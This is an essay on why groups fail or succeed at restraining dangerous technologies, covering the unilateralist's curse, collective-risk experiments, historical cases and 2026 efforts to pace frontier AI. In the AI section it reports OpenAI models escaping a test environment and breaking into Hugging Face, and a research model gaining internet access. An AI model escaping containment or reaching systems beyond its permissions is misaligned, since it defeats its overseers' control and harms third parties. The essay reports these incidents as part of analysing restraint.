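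### The unilateralist's curse

Even when nobody has anything to gain by rushing, a group of people who care only about the common good can do something most of them think is a mistake, if any one of them can do it alone. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) gives the example of scientists who accidentally create an airborne form of HIV. Most of them think publishing the discovery is too risky, but one disagrees and mentions it at a conference, and soon everybody knows about it.

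If each of *n* people has an independent probability *p* of wrongly judging a harmful act to be worthwhile, the probability that at least one of them goes ahead is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. At *p* = 1%, that is about 10% for ten people, 63% for a hundred and 99% for five hundred. Whether the act happens depends on the most optimistic person, and a larger group tends to include a more extreme optimist.

Bostrom and his co-authors derive *p* from errors of judgement. Suppose an act has a true value of −1, and a group of unselfish people each estimate that value without bias, but with a random error whose standard deviation is 1. Each person then has a 16% chance of thinking the act beneficial. The chance that somebody acts is about 50% with four people and about 97% with twenty, as in their example of twenty countries that could each cool the planet by spraying sulphates into the atmosphere.

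Their historical examples are less clear-cut. In 1939 the physicist Joseph Rotblat saw that uranium might sustain an explosive chain reaction, and at first he vowed to tell no one. When war broke out, he decided that Germany was probably working on a bomb and confided in colleagues, which helped start Britain's bomb project. He later concluded that he had overestimated the German threat. A better example of a plain mistake is Thomas Austin's release of a few rabbits in Australia in 1859, which he thought could do little harm.

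People who recognise that they are in such a situation can compensate by setting a higher bar for acting alone. If everyone else has declined to act, that is evidence that the person about to act has overestimated the value of acting. In one version of the model, in which harmful and beneficial acts are equally common, each of two people should act only if they estimate the value at 0.54 or more, and with four people the threshold rises to about 1. This rule requires no communication, but everyone has to adopt it, and confident people are the least likely to think it applies to them.

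The formula also assumes that people err independently, but scientists in the same field read the same papers and often make the same mistakes. If their errors were perfectly correlated, the chance that someone acts would stay at *p* however many there were. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, a reply to the idea, notes that people often invoke the curse when they want to stop somebody else. If every new idea needed general consent, many good ones would be lost. The argument for conformity is strongest for irreversible acts.

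The curse also works in reverse, which makes agreements fragile. If every signatory must ratify a treaty, one government that wrongly thinks it harmful can block it. If twenty governments each have an independent 5% chance of making this error, the chance that at least one blocks a good treaty is 64%. Although requiring unanimity for a dangerous experiment makes the world safer, requiring it for a ban makes the world less safe.

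### Experiments with a shared threshold

Economists and biologists have tested what people do when they face a shared loss. Manfred Milinski and colleagues (2008), in *The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change*, put students into thirty groups of six and gave each student €40. In each of ten rounds, a player could put €0, €2 or €4 into a common account. If the group's total reached €120, everyone kept what they had left. Otherwise, they all lost it with a probability of 90%, 50% or 10%, depending on the group. Five of the ten groups facing a 90% risk reached the target, compared with one of the ten facing 50% and none of the ten facing 10%.

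Only some of those failures were failures of coordination. A player who paid the fair share of €20 was certain to keep €20 if everyone else paid too. If nobody paid, each player would keep an average of €4 at a risk of 90%, €20 at 50% and €36 at 10%. So the students were better off missing the target at the lowest risk, and at 50% it made no difference on average. The clearest failures of coordination were at 90%, where half the groups missed the target even though meeting it would have left them with five times as much, on average, as paying nothing.

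Narrowly missing the target is an especially bad outcome in such games, because the group gives up almost as much as it would have by succeeding and still faces the risk of loss. In the longer-running experiments reported in *Assessing the effects of pandemic risk on cooperation and social norms*, groups needed an average of 50 units from each player. In the first wave, players gave slightly more than that when the risk of loss was 90%, but only about 48 units, or 96% of what was needed, when it was 60%.

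These players knew where the danger lay. In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg (2012) tested what happens when players don't. When players knew the threshold for catastrophe, most groups cooperated well enough to avoid it. Cooperation also survived uncertainty about how bad the catastrophe would be, but it collapsed when players were uncertain about where the threshold was.

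In a later experiment, the two researchers varied how uncertain the threshold was. *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* (Hurlstone, White and Newell, 2025) describes the design. Players in groups of ten could each buy up to ten poker chips at 10 cents apiece and ten more at €1 apiece. The chips stood for cuts in emissions, and every chip anyone bought paid each player 5 cents. If the group bought fewer chips than the threshold, every player lost €15.

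| Where players knew the threshold to be | Groups that avoided catastrophe |
|---|---|
| Exactly 150 | 80% |
| Between 145 and 155 | 40% |
| Between 140 and 160 | 0% |
| Between 135 and 165 | 0% |
| Between 100 and 200 | 0% |

The payoffs explain most of this pattern. When the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200, each extra chip in that range lowered the chance of losing €15 by about one percentage point. That was worth 15 cents to the buyer, or 20 cents with the 5-cent payment. The chip was worth €2 to the group, but an expensive chip cost €1, so every player wanted somebody else to buy it. When the threshold was between 145 and 155, the same chip lowered the risk by about ten points and was worth €1.55 to the buyer alone, more than it cost. The game changes from a stag hunt to a prisoner's dilemma when the range becomes wider than about 16 chips, which is between the widths of 10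 and 20 that Barrett and Dannenberg tested.

Hurlstone and his co-authors then tested whether a late warning could still prevent failure. In Australia, 240 people played Milinski's game, starting with $40 each. If a group failed, its members were certain to lose 90% of the money they had left. Judged against a threshold of $120, 90% of groups succeeded when they knew the threshold, and 30% did when they knew only that it lay between $0 and $240. Some groups got a warning halfway through that narrowed this range. When the new range was $108 to $132, 70% succeeded, and when it was $84 to $156, 40% did. With ten groups in each condition, the difference between 70% and 30% could easily be chance, though the rise in contributions after the precise warning was statistically significant.

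Communication also helps. *Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks* reports an experiment in which groups did better when players could tell one another how they felt about the game and how they expected it to go. These messages kept cooperative players from giving up after a bad start, but did not change the behavior of committed free riders.

The finding about thresholds rests partly on incentives that governments also face. It also rests on the behaviour of students playing for tens of euros, who are a poor stand-in for governments, which can build institutions over decades. Climate scientists cannot locate the important tipping points to within 10%, and experts disagree about whether AI or engineered viruses have a threshold at all. A warning that a danger exists somewhere ahead may therefore produce much less restraint than its seriousness would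 suggest. Measuring precisely where the danger begins could do more for cooperation than another warning about how bad it would be.

### Multipolar traps

Scott Alexander's blog post *Meditations on Moloch* (2014) describes more than a dozen situations in which competition seems to harm everyone. He calls them multipolar traps. People are competing for something and get the chance to gain more of it by sacrificing something else they value. Those who make the sacrifice pull ahead, and the rest must follow or lose out. In the end, their relative positions are about the same as before, but they are all worse off.

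One of his examples is a lake with a thousand fish farms, each earning $1,000 a month. Waste from each farm costs every farm $1 a month, so if they all pollute, their profits fall to zero. A filter costs $300 a month. If every farm uses one, each earns $700. But the first owner to disconnect the filter earns $999, so the owners disconnect one after another until nobody earns anything.

That is a prisoner's dilemma with a thousand players, and an arms race has much the same structure. Other items on Alexander's list work differently. In a dollar auction, the highest bidder wins a dollar, but the second-highest must also pay their bid. Someone who has bid 99 cents against a rival's dollar would rather bid $1.01 and lose a cent than stop and lose 99. The rival reasons the same way, so both keep raising their bids to avoid losing what they have already committed. This could happen with just two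 people who have only money to sacrifice.

Rats on an island, another of his examples, make no such choice. Those that spend their energy on eating and breeding leave more offspring than those that spend it on other things, so the population grows until the food supply can support no more and the rats are miserable. Cancer, also on the list, works by the same sort of selection among cells.

The examples have a common outcome but different mechanisms, so they need different remedies. Choices respond to incentives, so a tax on waste would save the fish farms. Selection works even when every individual would prefer to do the decent thing, because those who do it shrink as a share of the population. AI development plausibly involves both. A careful company may decide to rush, or it may stay careful and lose its investors and staff to a company that never had any scruples. Changing the minds of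 today's executives would help in the first case but do little in the second.

Alexander thought that traps often fail to close fully. Spare resources relieve the pressure to compete, physical limits restrict how far people can go, competitors sometimes win by giving people what they want, and people coordinate. In *Moloch Hasn't Won*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz connects the bleak conclusion to perfect competition, under which everything that doesn't help a competitor win eventually disappears. Few markets are that competitive. Only a handful of companies can afford to train the leading AI models, and companies of that size can usually give up a little speed without going bankrupt.

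Nintil's *Slaying Alexander's Moloch* objects that Alexander seems to assume people are completely selfish, and suggests that niceness might win even if people were 95% selfish. In the fish farm example it wouldn't, at least if being 95% selfish means counting a dollar lost by someone else as five cents. An owner who disconnects the filter gains $299 and costs the others $999, which the owner would count as about $50. But the objection gets stronger as more people are harmed. Someone who valued each stranger's life at a thousandth of their own would still think human extinction millions of times worse than their own death. Pure selfishness is therefore a weak explanation of why anyone would knowingly gamble with extinction. Disagreement about the odds and each racer's belief that a less careful rival will otherwise get there first both explain more.

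### Communities that govern their commons

In *Collective Intelligence as Infrastructure for Reducing Broad Global Catastrophic Risks*, Yang and Sandberg (2023) argue that it is too narrow to treat global risks only as coordination problems of the kind these models describe. Such models usually have a few types of agent and fixed, explicit rules, whereas large groups of people keep inventing new ways to cooperate.

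The best evidence for this comes from Elinor Ostrom, a political scientist who shared the 2009 Nobel prize in economics. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), she examined pastures, forests, fisheries and irrigation systems that their users had managed jointly, in some cases for centuries. The Swiss village of Törbel has limited grazing on its shared alpine meadows since 1517 by forbidding anyone to send up more cows than they could feed through the winter. A local official could fine offenders and keep half the money, which was a strong incentive to enforce the rule.

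Ostrom also compared communities that failed with those that succeeded. In the lasting ones, people generally knew who was entitled to use the resource and had a say in the rules. Monitors answered to the users, and penalties began small and rose for repeat offenders. The villagers had changed the payoffs of their prisoner's dilemma themselves, without a distant government. Experiments support a similar conclusion. Irwin, in *Implications for climate-change policy of research on cooperation in social dilemmas*, a background paper for the World Bank, concludes that cooperation does better when cooperators can punish defectors while still cooperating. Without such a penalty, the only way to punish a polluter is to pollute as well, which also hurts everyone who kept their word.

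This is strong evidence against the claim that people who share a resource are bound to ruin it, but weaker evidence about dangerous technologies. According to *The Struggle to Govern the Commons* (Thomas Dietz, Ostrom and Paul Stern, 2003), a shared resource is easier to govern when people can monitor it with little effort, talk face to face and keep outsiders away, and when both the resource and the technology for exploiting it change at a moderate rate. Frontier AI changes far too fast to meet the last condition, and experiments inside a biology laboratory are harder to monitor than cattle on a pasture.

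Villages also learn by trial and error. If Törbel had set its grazing limit too high, the villagers would have had a bad summer and then a chance to correct it, whereas no one could correct a rule that had allowed extinction. But the most dangerous technologies have many smaller failures before the worst one, and governments can learn from those. The Montreal Protocol, which phased out chemicals that harm the ozone layer, suggests that states can sometimes do this, at least when substitutes are cheap.

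### Who creates the danger?

Luke Kemp argues in *Agents of Doom* (2021) that a small number of powerful organisations create the main hazards in pursuit of power and profit, and that everyone else has to live with the risk. Calling the problem a coordination failure implies instead that humanity as a whole is responsible. The evidence supports Kemp's claim that the hazards come from a small number of organisations. Few states have nuclear weapons, a handful of companies lead in AI, and according to the Carbon Majors database, 78 fossil fuel producers account for more than 70% of the carbon dioxide that industry has ever emitted.

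On this view, the usual game-theory models leave out most of the people in danger. A farmer in Kenya is not a player in the game between two AI companies, and their payoffs don't include the farmer's losses. The companies might coordinate perfectly on a level of risk that suits them both but that the farmer would never accept. That would be a failure of accountability, and more trust between the companies could make it worse.

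One reply is that these organisations respond to incentives too. Oil companies extract oil because billions of people with few alternatives buy it. Nuclear states justify their arsenals by pointing to other nuclear states. If a company's board replaced a reckless chief executive with a cautious one and nothing else changed, competition might soon push the company back to its earlier behaviour. National and international institutions have also left those incentives in place.

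The reply is correct but incomplete, because it treats incentives as if the people who face them had no part in shaping them. Fossil fuel companies spent decades misleading the public about climate change, and subsidies and tax breaks have helped keep their product cheap. This fits Schmachtenberger's point that strong interests corrupt the laws meant to restrain them, which no player can do in a symmetrical game between equals.

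Concentration also makes some remedies easier. A dozen AI developers are much easier to inspect than a million laboratories. If each has a 1% chance of making the fatal mistake, the formula for the unilateralist's curse gives an 11% chance that at least one of the dozen developers will make it, and near certainty that at least one of the million laboratories will. These advantages last only while the technology remains expensive. If dangerous biology or AI becomes cheap enough for small groups, as Joy feared, Kemp's short list of culprits will no longer account for most of the danger.

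## How often has a dangerous technology been slowed or steered?

Governments, companies and scientists have stopped or slowed many dangerous technologies. By definition, meta existential risk comes from technologies that people cannot stop, and this history makes that claim false if taken literally. But most of the technologies people have stopped or slowed were easier to restrain than AI or engineered viruses.

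Game theory suggests four things to check in each case. An agreement is easier to reach when few actors have to join it, and easier to keep when they can see each other cheat. With a good substitute for the technology, everyone gives up less, and harm that has already happened helps settle whether the danger is real.

| Technology | Who had to hold back | Could others see cheating? | Was there a substitute? | Was harm visible first? |
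|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | Dozens of states | Usually | For allies of a nuclear state | Yes |
| Ozone-depleting chemicals | Every state, but few manufacturers | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| Biological weapons | Every state | No | For nuclear states | Partly |
| Heritable gene editing | Thousands of clinics and laboratories | Rarely | For most couples | No |
| Mirror life | A few laboratories now, perhaps many later | Not reliably | For most uses | No |

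### Nuclear weapons

In 1963 President John F. Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 states might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Today nine do: the United States, Russia, Britain, France, China, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea. Matthijs Maas's essay *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022) estimates that states undertook or considered about 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes and abandoned most of them. Nine programmes led to today's arsenals, and the other 22 to 29, roughly three-quarters, did not. South Africa went furthest before turning back, building six bombs and then dismantling them before it joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1991.

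Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which opened for signature in 1968, states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and let inspectors check their reactors and fuel plants. These facilities are large and hard to hide, but inspectors missed a secret programme in Iraq until after the Gulf War of 1991. They did catch North Korea in 1992, when its plutonium samples contradicted its declaration, but nobody was willing or able to stop the programme, and the country tested a bomb in 2006.

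Many states could also rely on a nuclear ally instead of building their own weapons. Japan, West Germany and South Korea had American protection, and in the 1970s the United States pressed South Korea and Taiwan hard to end their weapons programmes. So some apparent restraint was a bargain with a stronger state, or obedience to one. The superpowers had nobody to protect them, and although they cut their arsenals deeply after the Cold War, neither gave them up.

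The history of nuclear testing shows that a ban can be easier to agree on when it leaves states a substitute. In 1954 fallout from an American test sickened the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, and researchers later found radioactive strontium in children's teeth. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed in 1963 to stop testing in the atmosphere, where other states could detect the debris. They could still test underground, and did so for decades. A treaty banning all tests, including underground ones, opened for signature in 1996 but has never entered into force, although most nuclear states stopped testing in the 1990s.

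### Ozone-depleting chemicals

Manufacturers once used chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland predicted that CFCs would damage the ozone layer, which blocks harmful ultraviolet light. British scientists reported a seasonal hole in the layer over Antarctica in 1985, and two years later governments agreed on the Montreal Protocol. Every member of the United Nations has since joined, and they have phased out about 99% of the chemicals it controls.

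Conditions for the Montreal Protocol were unusually good. A small number of companies made most of the world's CFCs, and the largest, DuPont, could expect to sell the replacements. The US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that the health benefits of cutting CFCs would far exceed the costs. The United States, the biggest player, would probably have gained even by acting alone, so it did not face a prisoner's dilemma. The treaty's members also restricted trade in CFCs with countries that stayed out, and rich members paid poorer ones to switch.

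Anyone with the right instruments can detect cheating, because CFCs mix into the air. In 2018 researchers reported that emissions of one of them, CFC-11, had been rising for several years when they should have been falling. Another team traced 40 to 60% of the increase to eastern China. The Chinese government cracked down, and emissions fell again. Replacing CFCs did create a smaller problem, because some of the substitutes turned out to be powerful greenhouse gases. Governments made a further agreement in 2016 to start phasing those down.

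### Biological weapons

America renounced biological weapons in 1969, and the Biological Weapons Convention that followed bans developing or stockpiling them. The Soviet Union signed the convention and then greatly expanded its weapons programme. Tens of thousands of people eventually worked on it, many of them for Biopreparat, an organisation that supposedly made medicines and vaccines.

In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. The United States suspected the truth, but the Biological Weapons Convention gave it no right to send inspectors, and Russia admitted to the weapons programme only in 1992. Even regular inspections might have missed much of the programme, because a fermenter that grows anthrax looks much like one that makes vaccines.

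The convention probably helped. The United States kept its promise, and few states are now under serious suspicion, though in 2024 the State Department assessed that Russia and North Korea had offensive programmes. But a high rate of compliance is less reassuring for a contagious weapon than for most others, because a single laboratory could in principle start a pandemic that kills people everywhere.

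The United States may also have found it easy to give up biological weapons because it had nuclear weapons, which were more predictable and at least as destructive. A poorer state without nuclear weapons would have given up more by renouncing biological ones.

### Gene editing and mirror life

The next two cases relied more on scientists than on treaties. In November 2018 the Chinese researcher He Jiankui announced that he had edited the genomes of twin girls when they were embryos, making changes that their own children could inherit. Scientists around the world condemned him, and a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison. A 2020 survey by Françoise Baylis and colleagues found that 75 of the 96 countries with relevant policies prohibited starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo, and none explicitly allowed it.

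Apart from a third child from the same experiment, nobody announced the birth of another gene-edited child in the next six years. This is encouraging, given how many clinics and laboratories had some of the necessary skills. But He Jiankui publicised his own work, and a clinic that kept quiet might have escaped notice. There was also fairly little reason to edit embryos, since most couples who carry a serious genetic disease can already test their embryos and choose an unaffected one. The norm may be harder to maintain if editing becomes reliable enough to offer traits that parents want. By 2025, startups were raising money to study embryo editing.

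Mirror life, which nobody has created yet, is a much more dangerous possibility. In all known organisms, the building blocks of proteins are left-handed and the sugars in DNA are right-handed. In a mirror bacterium, all the molecules would have the opposite handedness. Immune systems detect and destroy microbes using molecules that have to fit them, as a glove fits a hand, so they might largely fail against a mirror bacterium. The viruses that normally kill bacteria couldn't infect it either. If it found enough food that has no handedness, it might spread through people, animals and plants with little to stop it.

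In December 2024 a group of 38 scientists set out these dangers in the journal *Science*. They argued that nobody should create mirror bacteria without compelling evidence that it would be safe, and that funders should not support attempts. Some of them had been working towards mirror cells. They thought success was at least a decade away.

This is the best counterexample to von Neumann's expectation that people would accept prohibition only after a disaster. But scientists agreed to hold back before anyone could build a mirror organism, and they have given up little so far. No company had one to sell, and chemists can make individual mirror molecules, which may be useful as drugs, without building anything that reproduces. The few laboratories closest to building one could also talk to one another directly. In twenty years, thousands of laboratories may be that close, and creating a mirror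 bacterium may take much less skill. The restraint may not last once many people can do it.

### How many cases are there?

Famous cases are a poor guide to how often restraint works. Maas has collected about 160 possible cases of technologies that people delayed, held back or abandoned, though many need further analysis. Even if every case were genuine, we would also need to know how often people had a similar opportunity and went ahead. Those 160 cases would be 80% of the total if there had been 200 opportunities, but only about 3% if there had been 5,000.

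Some technologies were delayed or abandoned for reasons that had little to do with danger. Weavers went thousands of years without the flying shuttle, apparently because nobody thought of it. Maas's Verfassungsblog essay attributes the early decline of electric cars partly to buyers who considered petrol cars more masculine, but limited batteries seem at least as good an explanation. In other cases, rival officials or high costs stopped a project. These examples count against the idea that every technology is developed as soon as it is feasible, but they aren't evidence that rivals can deliberately hold back from a technology they both want.

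Maas points to a bias in the other direction, because people remember the weapons that states built more than the ones they cancelled. Few people have heard that the physicist Edward Teller planned a bomb of 10 billion tons of TNT, about 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima. People may also assume that an abandoned weapon could never have worked, when in fact a government turned it down. The historical record also cannot include a failure of restraint that ended civilisation, because nobody would be left to record it.

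AI Impacts, a research group, uses a stricter test in its *Resisted Technological Temptations Project*. It looks for actors who might have expected to gain a lot from a technology but gave it up because of downsides that would not directly affect them. This excludes accidents of history, but it also excludes anyone who held back out of fear for themselves, and that fear is a natural reason to avoid an existential catastrophe. The researchers search for promising examples and then study them, so their work is more useful for learning how restraint happens than for estimating how often it does.

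According to *Incentivized technologies not pursued*, AI Impacts had investigated three such cases by late 2023. CFCs, human genetic engineering and various weapons were still on a longer list of plausible cases.

Geoengineering is the most striking of the three. Spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere would cost $1–10 billion a year and could bring the world benefits of $1–10 trillion a year by mid-century, according to AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023). Large countries could each gain at least tens of billions. No country has gone ahead, although the unilateralist's curse suggests that one would have by now.

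The explanation seems to be a norm among scientists against geoengineering research. Most climate scientists oppose it, and activists have stopped particular experiments. This leaves too little evidence that geoengineering is safe, which gives governments a reason not to use it. Governments also listen to much the same experts, so a single government is unlikely to misjudge the risk alone. But a norm like this can weaken quickly. After the editor of a leading climate journal broke the taboo, the number of papers on the subject rose more than twentyfold in two years.

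The other two cases are nuclear power and trials that deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine. AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* describes how strict safety rules made American nuclear plants about ten times as expensive to build. Companies then built fewer plants, so they learned less about building them cheaply and safely, which held the technology back further. Infecting volunteers might have brought Covid vaccines forward by more than a month and saved many thousands of lives. Ethics boards seldom approve such trials, partly because people blame a board when a volunteer is harmed but rarely when it blocks a trial that would have saved lives.

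The main doubt about these cases, which AI Impacts acknowledges, is whether anyone had a strong incentive to pursue the technologies. Preventing deaths from air pollution or Covid greatly benefits society, but an energy or vaccine company could capture only a small part of that benefit. A company that builds a much better AI model can expect to keep far more of the value it creates.

In both cases, society probably slowed the technology too much. Nuclear power kills far fewer people per unit of electricity than coal, and the volunteers in a vaccine trial could have consented to the risk. People can evidently slow a technology, but how much they slow it may depend more on memorable accidents and who gets the blame than on how dangerous it is.

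A fairer estimate of how often restraint works would come from listing attempts first and then checking how each one ended. The list of nuclear programmes comes close to this because it includes the states that built weapons. Restraint succeeded in about three-quarters of those cases, but the world still ended up with enough weapons for a catastrophe. The success rate is only part of what matters when a single failure may be irreversible.

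### AI compared with the earlier cases

AI has some of the features that made earlier restraint possible. Only about a dozen companies can build the most advanced models, and most are in the United States or China. Their data centres are as conspicuous as uranium enrichment plants. AI has also already caused visible harm. In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

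Other features of AI make restraint harder. Maas observes in his Verfassungsblog essay that developers were more likely to abandon technologies that took a long time to build, had an uncertain payoff and offered nothing profitable along the way. AI companies can sell each model while they work on the next. No single institution controls the field, and the public was less averse to AI than to some of the abandoned technologies.

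There is also no good substitute for better AI models. Today's models could remain useful, but a company that settled for them would risk losing customers to a rival that did not. AI Impacts points out that it may be hard to tell from the outside whether a data centre is training an AI or updating a search engine. If a single powerful system could endanger the whole world, controls as effective as those on nuclear power would still be inadequate.

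### What OpenAI did alone

In late July 2026, Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* described a growing consensus among AI leaders that a slowdown might soon be necessary but that no single lab could risk starting one. Within three weeks, OpenAI announced that it had slowed down unilaterally.

OpenAI had already paused staff access to a model built to work on tasks for long periods. Its *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), published on 20 July, attributes the pause to new kinds of failure that the company's tests had not caught. The announcement of 18 August went further. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) cites the break-in at Hugging Face and early evidence that Astra, a forthcoming model, might have reached the company's "critical" level of hacking ability.

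OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks. In this stage of training, a model attempts tasks and learns from scores for the results. When OpenAI announced the pause, its largest planned run was still on hold, and researchers were using smaller runs to test their safeguards. OpenAI also expanded its monitoring of models during training and testing, which it estimated would add about 20% to the computing cost of the monitored activity.

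In a second pause, OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. Its leaders later wrote that this came "at a real competitive cost" (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*).

The two pauses lasted under four weeks in total and probably set OpenAI back only modestly. The computation used in leading training runs would grow by about 12% in that time if it kept doubling every 5.2 months. OpenAI also had selfish reasons to pause, because its models had exposed holes in its security. Andrew Freedman, who heads the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, told Axios that more of OpenAI's researchers would have left without a pause (*OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*, 2026).

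Still, a leading company stopped some of its most important work without waiting for its rivals, which suggests that competition does not make all delay impossible. Those rivals did not follow its example. Four days before OpenAI's August announcement, Anthropic had said it would not need to pause as long as it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report. Its models may have been under better control, but competition gives each company a strong incentive to conclude that its own precautions are good enough, and outsiders could not easily check.

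### What the US government compelled

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models. Anthropic restored them on 1 July. A presidential order in June had set up a voluntary framework for giving the government early access to leading models, and stated that it imposed no licensing requirement. The government also asked OpenAI to limit the initial release of GPT-5.6, and OpenAI agreed. An analysis in Lawfare argued that the result was a licensing system in practice.

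The withdrawal is the clearest case of forced restraint in AI so far. It was quick because one government could give the order and one company had to obey. Customers would also have noticed if the company had kept selling the models. But withdrawing a model does not undo the research behind it, and officials would find it much harder to check whether a company had obeyed an order to stop training the next one.

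An order to a single company also doesn't end the race. The company's rivals can use the time to catch up, and the government has little power over those in other countries.

### What rivals agreed

On 28 July, 1,134 employees of leading AI companies that compete with each other published a joint letter called Pacing the Frontier. According to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, they asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The signatories included Anthropic's Dario Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta (Fortune, 2026). They wanted the ability to slow down if it became necessary, without committing anyone to use it.

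On 9 November, six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The signatories included France, Canada, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. They promised to allow outside testing "where appropriate" and to alert one another to serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limit on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. Without the two leading AI powers, the agreement can't do much to slow a race between them, though sharing alerts could be valuable even in a small group.

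Rules for military AI are moving even more slowly. On 21 November, after 13 years of discussion, governments at a UN conference in Geneva agreed to start developing international rules for autonomous weapons. Experts have two years to write a text. The governments have not decided whether it will be binding, and the United States and Russia have resisted binding rules. These weapons score badly on most of the four counts. Many states can build them, and an inspector would struggle to tell from the outside whether a drone needs a person's permission to fire.

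The most ambitious proposal came from OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, on 30 November. They suggested that AI developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and pass each limit only after showing that they have adequate safeguards. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve. The first limit would depend on whether people could still monitor what models do. But Constantin points out that they did not say where that limit should be, who would check that companies respected it, or what would happen to companies that exceeded it.

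Their proposed yardstick is perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text and is lower for better models. Before each token, or small piece of text, a model assigns a probability to every possible next token. Its loss is the average of −ln *p* over a long text, where *p* is the probability it gave to the token that came next, and its perplexity is *e* raised to the loss. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one in eight would have a perplexity of 8.

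OpenAI published its own scores to start the process. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a post in which OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged that this gave competitors a clearer picture of the company's position. Such openness can help rivals hold back together while they can still adjust to each other, though it could make a final sprint more dangerous.

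Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, responded on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's scores in return and offered to collaborate on shared measures, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. Companies measure perplexity before reinforcement learning, which teaches models skills such as solving science problems and writing code. A company at the limit could therefore hold its perplexity steady and put more effort into reinforcement learning, so a cap might push companies towards that kind of training without slowing them much.

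Another approach is to limit how much computing power companies use to make AI more capable. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that each company log how it uses its chips and publish a summary. In their example, a company uses 66% of its computing power to develop new capabilities when there is no slowdown. During a slowdown, it uses 20% for that work and 51% to serve customers. They find that their basic method is too weak to verify a slowdown if companies try to cheat. They argue that more thorough auditing could reduce the error to about 6%, which would be enough to distinguish 20% from 66%.

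Auditors would also need to agree on what to count. The simplest rule is to count everything an AI company does, which leaves no loophole but also restricts safety research. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, would exempt some safety and product work, but would rather count harmless work by mistake than miss work that speeds up progress. A company under pressure would have a strong incentive to relabel its research as exempt, just as Soviet weapons scientists used vaccine production as cover.

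Someone would still have to punish violations of a shared limit. Mowshowitz (2026) explains in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei wants legislation to give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees and to impose a speed limit on AI that improves itself. American law could bind every American company at once, which would address the worry that a careful company will fall behind the others. Amodei relies on other ways of slowing down Chinese developers, and on an American lead large enough to leave time for precautions. By early December 2026, the leading companies had exchanged data and proposals but had not adopted a shared limit.

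## How does one technology make another more dangerous?

Most agreements to restrain a technology cover only that technology. The Biological Weapons Convention, for example, has no rules about language models, though a language model might help someone make a biological weapon. According to the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge, researchers also typically study AI, biotechnology, climate change and nuclear war separately, even though each can affect the others.

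One technology can make another more dangerous by reducing the skill or money needed to misuse it, by undermining whatever has kept people from using it, or by weakening the institutions that would respond to a disaster. People can also become dependent on a technology they adopt as a remedy.

### AI and the skill needed for biology

The DNA for many viruses is already cheap, so the main obstacle to making one is skill. A language model that answers questions for weeks might make up for some of the skill a beginner lacks.

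Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested in a real laboratory whether language models help novices do biological work. In the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, worked alone for eight weeks on tasks that together modelled making a virus. The researchers randomly chose 77 of them to use leading language models without the usual safety filters, as well as the internet. The other 76 had only the internet. Four of the 77 people with language models (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without them (6.6%).

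AI may still have been useful. So few people succeeded in either group that AI could have cut the success rate by three-quarters or multiplied it by 2.6. The group with AI did better on four of the five tasks, and more of its members reached each of 21 steps out of the 22 that the researchers tracked. When Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks afterwards, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

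Studies of computer-based work have found much larger effects. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices eight sets of difficult biology problems. Those with language models were about four times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% confidence interval: 2.6 to 6.9). Experts attempted four of the sets without AI, and the novices with AI did better than them on three. But the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, while the novices had ample time. Only ten people did the written and multiple-choice problems. The models alone often did better than the novices using them, so people with more practice using AI might gain more from it.

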